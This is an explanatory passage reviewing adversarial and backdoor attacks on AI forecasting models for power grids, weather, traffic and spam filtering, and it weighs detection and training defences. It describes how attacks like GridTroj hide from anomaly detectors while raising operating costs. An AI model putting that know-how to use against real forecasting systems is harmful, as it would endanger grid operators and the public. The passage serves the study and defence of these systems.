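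In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) propose GridTroj, which chooses a false forecast that makes the grid operator's plan more expensive. They tested it in simulations of distribution networks, the local part of the grid, where operators plan ahead using forecasts of solar and wind power. GridTroj searches historical records for stretches of data that would lead to an expensive plan if used as today's forecast. It then adjusts the most damaging candidates to increase the cost further, within physical constraints and a limit on the size of the adjustment.

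The historical pattern starts out believable, but adjusting it could make it implausible, so the limits matter. The search is heuristic, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that it finds the worst possible forecast.

A backdoored model won't always reproduce its target exactly. GridTroj therefore uses a small network that estimates how much each kind of deviation from the target would reduce the damage. This surrogate model of the planning stage helps training concentrate on the deviations that matter most to the attacker. A separate penalty discourages jagged or physically impossible patterns.

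Chen and colleagues compared GridTroj with the two fixed-pattern attacks and with CODP, which multiplies the forecast by a constant factor. The cost columns in the table show how much more operation cost than it would have under a plan made with perfect knowledge, averaged over four standard test networks. Economic dispatch decides when to buy power and use batteries, and the combined task adds voltage control and electric vehicle charging. The last two columns show the area under the ROC curve for two anomaly detectors, where random guessing would score 50.

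| Attack | Excess cost, economic dispatch | Excess cost, combined task | Detector USAD | Detector FCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GridTroj | 18.5% | 27.8% | 50.4 | 50.5 |
| BadTime | 15.0% | 19.9% | 52.3 | 60.6 |
| BackTime | 13.3% | 17.2% | 66.0 | 72.8 |
| CODP | 12.3% | 16.6% | 78.2 | 82.1 |
| No attack | 1.3% | 3.1% | – | – |

GridTroj caused the most damage and was the hardest to detect. The gap was even wider in a third task, voltage control, where GridTroj raised power losses and penalties to 87% above the optimum, compared with 60% for BadTime and 11% without an attack. GridTroj also did more damage per unit of change in the forecast. Its forecasts showed almost no obvious physical violations, whereas BackTime and BadTime sometimes produced forecasts of solar power at night or wind power that didn't match the wind speed.

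The comparison with CODP is uneven because CODP ran on a linear regression, a much weaker forecasting model than the one behind the other three attacks. On one of the test networks, CODP's squared error on clean inputs was more than twice that of an untouched modern model, so part of its excess cost comes from ordinary bad forecasting. CODP also alters half of the training samples, which probably makes it easier to detect. BackTime and BadTime are fairer comparisons because they used the same kind of model as GridTroj.

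A backdoor also has to stay hidden when the trigger is absent. GridTroj's average absolute error on clean inputs was 4 to 16% higher than the untouched model's, depending on the network. An operator without a clean version to compare would be unlikely to notice this. The detectors were trained only on clean data, with no information about the attack, so their near-random scores apply to general-purpose checks. Chen and colleagues didn't ask grid operators to judge the false forecasts.

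In one simulated day, the model predicted too much solar power. The error didn't change the settings of the voltage equipment, but because of it the batteries stored too little energy beforehand. The network had to buy electricity at peak prices and interrupt the charging of electric vehicles in the evening.

### What plausibility costs the attacker

The attacker gave up most of the possible damage to the factories by keeping the input changes inconspicuous. Raising the attack budget fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, multiplied the added costs by between 13 and 24. Small changes mostly leave the plan alone or swap hours with similar prices, and mistakes are expensive only when the forecast gets large price differences wrong. Kortmann and Cramer measured the damage lost by hiding the altered inputs, but not how much more the attacker would lose by also keeping the price curve believable.

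The GridTroj experiments don't settle whether making an attack plausible limits the damage it can do. The most realistic patterns also did the most damage, but the simple shapes they were compared with were never chosen for their effect on costs, so an attack could be both more realistic and more damaging than those shapes. A proper test would compare the damage GridTroj does with and without its physical limits, and Chen and colleagues don't report one. They did remove the step that selects patterns from history, which reduced the excess cost by 11 to 17%, so most of GridTroj's advantage over BackTime came from other parts of the method.

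The attackers also had different powers. An attacker who changes only the inputs to a trained price model is limited by how strongly the model responds to small changes. A backdoor attacker can train the model to produce a large false forecast when it receives a small trigger. This removes much of the trade-off between a subtle input and a damaging output, provided the attacker can tamper with the training data and later insert the trigger.

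Both studies suggest that an attacker can gain some plausibility without doing less damage by leaving out changes that don't affect the plan. Much of the untargeted attack on the price model was wasted on moving the whole curve, and the mirror attack did more harm with a smaller forecast error. Once an attack leaves out all such changes, it can do more damage only by making larger or stranger ones. For GridTroj, the historical record sets a rough limit, because the false forecast has to stay close to something that really happened.

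## Can a manipulation with a plausible output still be detected?

A believable map alone gives a forecaster no reason to doubt it, but the forecaster can also test the model's input data and check whether the forecast follows from that data. To go undetected, an attack has to pass every check that someone runs, and the surrogate losses published so far cover only some of these checks.

### Testing the input data

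Weather services already filter their measurements with hand-written rules. According to Imgrund and colleagues, these rules check whether each observation fits its neighbours and earlier readings, and whether it lies within a reasonable range of the best estimate. The rules are meant to catch ordinary errors, so a perturbation smaller than normal measurement noise can pass them.

Imgrund and colleagues therefore tried a more sensitive test on their GenCast attack. If the natural error in the data has the standard deviation σ_b, and the attacker adds independent noise with the standard deviation ε, the variances add up to

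σ_b² + ε²

A chi-square test for variance compares the measured variance s² of n values with the known σ_b². Without an attack, n·s²/σ_b² follows a chi-square distribution, and the test raises an alarm if this value is too high to be explained by chance. Small amounts of added noise are hard to detect this way because noise with a tenth of the natural standard deviation raises the variance by only 1%. With 65,160 independent values, one for each point of GenCast's grid, the measured variance fluctuates by about 0.55% by chance, and the attack added less noise than that.

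Imgrund and colleagues made several assumptions that favoured the defender. They assumed that the natural error is normally distributed with the same variance everywhere and at all times, and that the defender knows this variance exactly. Real services have only estimates of it. For each target, the researchers estimated the smallest amount of noise needed to make the forecast extreme and calculated how likely the test was to detect it.

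| Attack | Wind speed | Temperature | Rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imgrund and colleagues | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |
| DP-Attacker | 95.04% | 45.85% | 95.33% |
| AdvDM | over 99.99% | 99.92% | over 99.99% |

The two older attacks usually need much more noise for the same effect, so the test detects them in most cases. Imgrund and colleagues conclude that statistical detection is not a viable defence for weather forecasting.

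They don't state the significance level, which is the share of clean inputs the test would flag. A test for excess variance flags attacked data at least as often as clean data, so at the common level of 5%, every rate in the first row would be at least 5%. If all three variables had the same level, it can't have been above 0.20%. A higher level would have caught more attacks but also flagged more clean data. Without the level, readers can't tell how much better than chance the test did.

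The test also models the perturbation as random noise, although PGD sets every value for its effect on the forecast. A single variance doesn't show where the changes are, so a test for suspicious patterns might do better. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that other models of the error could improve detection.

The chi-square test uses only inputs, so it does not measure whether outputs are plausible. For example, the unnaturally cold North Sea in the altered heat-wave forecast could not have triggered it.

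Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic (2026) suggest further input checks in *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems*, a white paper issued by the IT company Eviden and published by ECMWF. The views are the writers' own. They recommend testing for shifts in the data's distribution, for example with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They also suggest comparing the whole state with earlier states, and each station with its neighbours, which is how observers noticed the odd readings at Charles de Gaulle.

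Mahendran and colleagues concede that some attacks could evade such monitoring, but argue that it still restricts attackers. When Kortmann and Cramer increased the perturbation budget fivefold in their attack on electricity prices, the added costs rose at least 13-fold. A check that only keeps attackers to a small budget could therefore prevent most of the damage.

### When the attacker knows about the detector

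Road traffic provides a test of a detector against an attacker who tries to look normal. Zhang (2026), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting*, attacks neural networks that predict traffic from road sensors. The attacker controls a few sensors and wants the model to predict a jam on a chosen route, for example to make drivers avoid it. The attack minimises

Σ ℓ(fᵢ(x + δ), y_jam) + λ₁‖δ‖₁ + λ₂R_space + λ₃R_time

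The first sum covers the targeted sensors, and y_jam is a low speed. The term ‖δ‖₁ adds up the sizes of all changes, which keeps the number of altered readings small. R_space adds up how far each reading is from the average of its neighbours. R_time adds up |zₜ − 2zₜ₋₁ + zₜ₋₂| for each sensor's successive readings z. This value is 0 when the readings fall steadily (60, 50, 40) and 20 when they fall suddenly (60, 60, 40). Individual changes can be large, because a hacked sensor can report any speed within its range.

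The penalties apply only to the altered readings. But the forecast consists of the same kind of values, so readings that resemble a real jam should also lead to a believable forecast of one.

The attack increased the forecast error on the targeted roads several-fold, but the average error across the network barely changed. Any check based on an overall average would probably miss such an attack.

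Zhang's defence, VetTraffic, examines each sensor separately. It computes how much a reading differs from those upstream and downstream and how abruptly it changes. A neural network turns these measurements into a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the forecasting model receives the scores along with the original readings. Replacing suspicious readings with an average of their neighbours instead would discard information, and it would fail if the attacker had altered the neighbours too.

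The detector relies on much the same regularities that the attacker's penalties preserve. Zhang therefore tested it against an attacker who knew both the forecasting model and the detector and could compute gradients through both. VetTraffic still did better than adversarial training (training on attacked data) in 13 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean data. Its advantage was largest against an attack absent from its training.

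These results measure how well the model forecasts under attack, so they don't show how many attacks an operator would notice. A false jam that closely resembles a real one also remains a problem for any defence. Zhang points out that a model trained to discount such readings will discount real congestion too.

### Physical consistency

Imgrund and colleagues suggest that physical inconsistencies could reveal their attack, which does nothing to avoid them. One relation a defender could test is geostrophic balance. Away from the equator and the ground, wind blows roughly along lines of equal pressure, at a speed of about

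v = Δp / (ρ · f_c · Δx)

Here Δp is the pressure difference over the distance Δx, ρ is the density of the air, and f_c depends on latitude and the Earth's rotation. At 45 degrees latitude and sea-level air density, a difference of 2 hPa over 100 km corresponds to a wind of about 16 m/s. If a map shows 30 m/s there, the wind doesn't fit the pressure.

The best place to apply the test depends on the attack. GenCast tends to produce consistent maps even from altered input, so inconsistencies may be easier to find in the input. Cyc-Attack changes the finished forecast, so the output is the better place to look for them.

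Genuine data don't satisfy these relations exactly either, because measurements contain errors and the balance itself is only approximate. Learned models add their own errors, and *PhysXAI* (2026) cites research in which the models' physical consistency often deteriorated faster than their accuracy. An unmanipulated forecast may therefore fail a strict test. A fairer test would compare a suspicious forecast with the same model's ordinary forecasts for the same number of days ahead.

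Existing tools may also be too coarse. *PhysXAI* describes an evaluation framework that computes global totals for quantities such as drift in atmospheric mass. These totals can reveal a poor model, but moving one hurricane would hardly change them.

### Real extremes also look suspicious

An anomaly detector learns the patterns in normal data and flags data that don't fit them. This doesn't require knowledge of how an attack works. However, Imgrund and colleagues warn that extreme weather is anomalous by definition. False alarms would therefore tend to come on the days when a correct forecast matters most. The detector would also have little to flag when an attacker hides a storm, because the altered forecast shows ordinary weather.

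Even a very good detector would produce mostly false alarms if attacks were rare. Suppose an attacker manipulates 1 forecast in 10,000, and the detector catches every manipulated forecast but also flags 1% of the genuine ones. Out of a million forecasts, 100 are manipulated and 999,900 are genuine. The detector flags all 100 manipulated forecasts and 9,999 genuine ones, so only about 1 alarm in 101 is real.

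In general, if p is the share of manipulated forecasts, t the share of those that the detector catches, and a the share of genuine forecasts that it flags, then

share of alarms that are real = pt / (pt + (1 − p)a)

The table applies this formula to other detectors, again with 100 manipulated forecasts in a million.

| Manipulated forecasts flagged | Genuine forecasts flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
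|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1 in 101 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 50 | 1,000 | 1 in 21 |
| 100% | 0.01% | 100 | 100 | 1 in 2 |
| 3% | 1% | 3 | 9,999 | 1 in 3,334 |

The detector in the second row misses half the attacks, but its alarms are almost five times as likely to be correct as those of the first. If two checks each had a false-alarm rate of 1% and were independent, requiring both to agree would reduce the rate to 0.01%. In practice they would not be independent, because a real hurricane could easily trigger both.

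Whether this false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on the number of forecasts. At a rate of 1%, a service that issues four forecasts a day would get about 15 false alarms a year, which its staff could investigate. If the detector checked 1,000 cities separately in each forecast, it would raise about 40 false alarms a day.

The 1 in 10,000 figure is only an assumption. Mahendran and colleagues know of no attack on an AI weather model outside theoretical settings, so the real share may be far lower. If it were one in a million, only about 1 in 10,000 of the first detector's alarms would be real. Forecasters who get such an alarm therefore have good reason to run another check but little reason to withdraw a storm warning.

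### Does the forecast follow from the data?

A defender can run a conventional physics-based model on the same starting data and compare the results. An attacker fits the perturbation to the weights of one learned model, so it may have much less effect on a model that works differently. Mahendran and colleagues consider attacks on physics-based models possible in principle but too demanding in practice. Learned models are easier to attack because their gradients are readily available.

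Imgrund and colleagues discuss making this comparison only when the learned model predicts extreme weather, which would preserve most of its speed advantage. But this would miss an attack that hides extreme weather. The altered forecast for Cyclone Amphan, for example, showed no rain in the target area, so it would not have prompted a comparison. Comparing every forecast would avoid this problem but require running the slower model every time. Weather centres that already run both kinds of model could do this with little extra work.

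A disagreement between the models doesn't show which one is wrong. Imgrund and colleagues note that learned models have sometimes predicted extreme events earlier and more accurately than conventional ones. A service that always trusted the physics-based forecast would lose some of these early warnings. Agreement doesn't prove that the forecasts are right, since a large enough change to the measurements could make both forecasts wrong.

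Adding more learned models could also make an attack harder. Mahendran and colleagues suggest that there may be no perturbation within the normal noise that fools all of them, and that disagreement between forecasts may reveal low confidence. Running a single model many times is less useful because an attacker can optimise the perturbation over many random draws, as Imgrund and colleagues did, so all the runs may show the same false event.

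Observers can also wait and compare the first part of the forecast with the actual weather. *Forecasting Fails* acknowledges that observers may become suspicious if a forecast diverges from its expected course or fails a comparison with real data. WAAPO's penalties on the intermediate forecasts don't keep them close to the actual weather. For Amphan, satellite images would have contradicted the false forecast before the storm reached land, though perhaps too late for a full evacuation.

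Explanation methods test the relation between inputs and prediction more directly. A saliency map uses gradients to show which inputs most influenced a prediction. If a forecast heat wave in France depended mainly on a few unrelated measurements elsewhere, a meteorologist might investigate them. However, Mahendran and colleagues warn that small changes in the input can alter an explanation completely, and that attackers can manipulate explanations too. An attacker can change the prediction while requiring the explanation to stay the same, much as a surrogate loss keeps the output plausible.

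### Protecting the data and the model

Preventing the manipulation would make detection less important. Imgrund and colleagues recommend that safety-critical users, such as the military, rely only on trusted and carefully validated data. This restriction would probably reduce accuracy, because satellites supply nearly 90% of the data that weather services assimilate, and agencies in many countries operate them. A determined attacker might also compromise a trusted source without anyone noticing.

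Keeping a model's weights secret would also help. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that an attacker who could only observe how each change affects a forecast issued every 12 hours would need 500 days for 1,000 attempts, and black-box attacks usually need more attempts than that. The attacker could instead train a surrogate model on the published forecasts, but that would also take a long time. However, open models let other researchers find errors and build on the work.

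Imgrund and colleagues want services to delay large-scale use of AI weather models unless they can fully trust their data. But Mahendran and colleagues regard the attacks as mostly theoretical and recommend better monitoring, secure data processing and exercises in which a "red team" plays the attacker. They have the most confidence in securing the data, since attackers might evade monitoring and adversarial training could make forecasts worse.

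### Training against restricted adversaries

Adversarial training aims to make attacks less effective. It can also help with detection, because an attacker who needs a larger perturbation is easier to catch. But the simulated attacks used in training have to resemble real ones. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* that an unrestricted simulated attacker produces nonsensical data, and that a classifier trained on such data does worse in practice.

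One example is a spam email that reads "Your account has been compromised! Click here to recover it." The spammer can get it past a simple filter by rewording it as "Your account is in danger! Click here to fix it." A string of random letters gets past the filter even more easily, with an attacker's loss of 0.443 compared with 0.869 for the reworded email. An unrestricted attacker would therefore choose the random letters, even though nobody would click on them.

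To prevent this, Benfield and colleagues require the altered data to stay similar to the original. The defender first chooses the classifier's weights w. The attacker sees them and changes the data from X⁰ to X, choosing from the set

S(w) = all X that minimise f(w, X), subject to d(Xᵢ, Xᵢ⁰) ≥ κ for every item i

Here f is the attacker's loss, d measures similarity, and κ is the lowest similarity allowed. The defender anticipates this choice and solves

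minimise over w the largest value of F(w, X) for any X in S(w)

F is the classifier's loss on ordinary training data and on the altered data with its true labels. The program is "bilevel" because one optimisation problem contains another, and "pessimistic" because, if several choices are equally good for the attacker, the defender prepares for the most harmful one.

For text, d is the cosine similarity between the numerical representations of the two versions:

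d(x, x⁰) = x·x⁰ / (‖x‖ ‖x⁰‖)

The reworded email has a similarity of 0.992 to the original and the random letters have 0.735, so setting κ to 0.9 rules them out.

Benfield and colleagues tested the method on 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2006 and on a collection of about 3.2 million genuine and fake Amazon reviews, of which they used those up to 2012. They trained on the earliest 2,000 items in each set and tested on later years, so the changes in the test data came from real spammers and reviewers. Their measure of success was

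P₄ = 4·TP·TN / (4·TP·TN + (TP + TN)(FP + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of spam and legitimate items identified correctly, FP is the number of legitimate items marked as spam, and FN is the number of spam items marked as legitimate. A filter that marks everything as spam scores zero because TN is zero.

Both the restricted and the unrestricted bilevel models beat an ordinary classifier in every test year. The restriction improved the scores only slightly, and its main benefit was making them more consistent. The result of the optimisation depends on its starting point, and over 100 random starting points the restricted model's scores varied much less. The loosest limit tested, κ = 0.9, consistently had a lower median score than 0.99 and 0.999, which supports the idea that too much freedom makes the simulated attacker unrealistic. However, the main comparison uses the best settings for each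 year, which the operator of a real filter could not have known in advance.

Benfield and colleagues use the same program in their regression study, which has the example of the homeowner who lies about the distance to the station. There, the similarity limit applies to details such as a house's age and location. Suppose a house has six such details, each 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the distance to 0 gives a cosine similarity of 0.91 to the truth, while halving it gives 0.98. A limit of 0.95 therefore allows the simulated owner only the more believable lie, halving the distance. But the limit would miss a doubling of all six values, because the similarity would stay at exactly 1.

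The experiments used 4,898 wines and 414 houses. The researchers altered 10% of the test data to raise the predicted quality or price by two standard deviations, with a random similarity limit between 0.8 and 1 for each item. The squared error was lowest with κ = 0.95, when the simulated attacker controlled only one wine or two houses in the training data. The error generally rose as the attacker controlled more items, until it was close to that of ordinary regression.

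These tests were rather favourable to the defence. The simulated test attacks followed the same kind of similarity rule as those in training and were computed against an initial set of weights instead of those of the final, defended model. An attacker who knew the final weights might do more damage.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* uses a detector instead of a similarity limit to restrict the attacker. The table shows the model's average absolute errors before and after training against attackers who had to evade the detector. The units differ between datasets.

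| Dataset | Clean, before | Attacked, before | Clean, after | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco traffic | 0.0121 | 0.0692 | 0.0127 | 0.0655 |
| River flow | 10.62 | 12.06 | 7.35 | 10.10 |
| US births | 379.1 | 380.3 | 366.1 | 367.2 |

On the traffic data, the additional training reduced the error under attack by about 5% and raised the clean error by a similar percentage. The river-flow errors fell more, but the attack then added 2.75 to the clean error, compared with 1.44 before the additional training. The training seems to have improved the river-flow model's forecasts rather than its resistance to the attack.

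Adversarial training is even harder for weather models. Imgrund and colleagues expect it to require an extremely large amount of computation for large models or to reduce their accuracy. Mahendran and colleagues point out that small differences in the atmosphere can determine whether a storm develops, so a model should sometimes respond strongly to a small change. They advise training only on perturbations that exploit a specific weakness in the model and change its forecast much more than they should.

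These training methods restrict changes to the data but not to the predictions. This hardly matters in the spam and house-price studies, because the output is a single label or number. Simulating an attacker who must also keep a weather map believable would require a further limit on the predictions, such as R(f(x + δ)) ≤ ρ, but none of these studies includes one.
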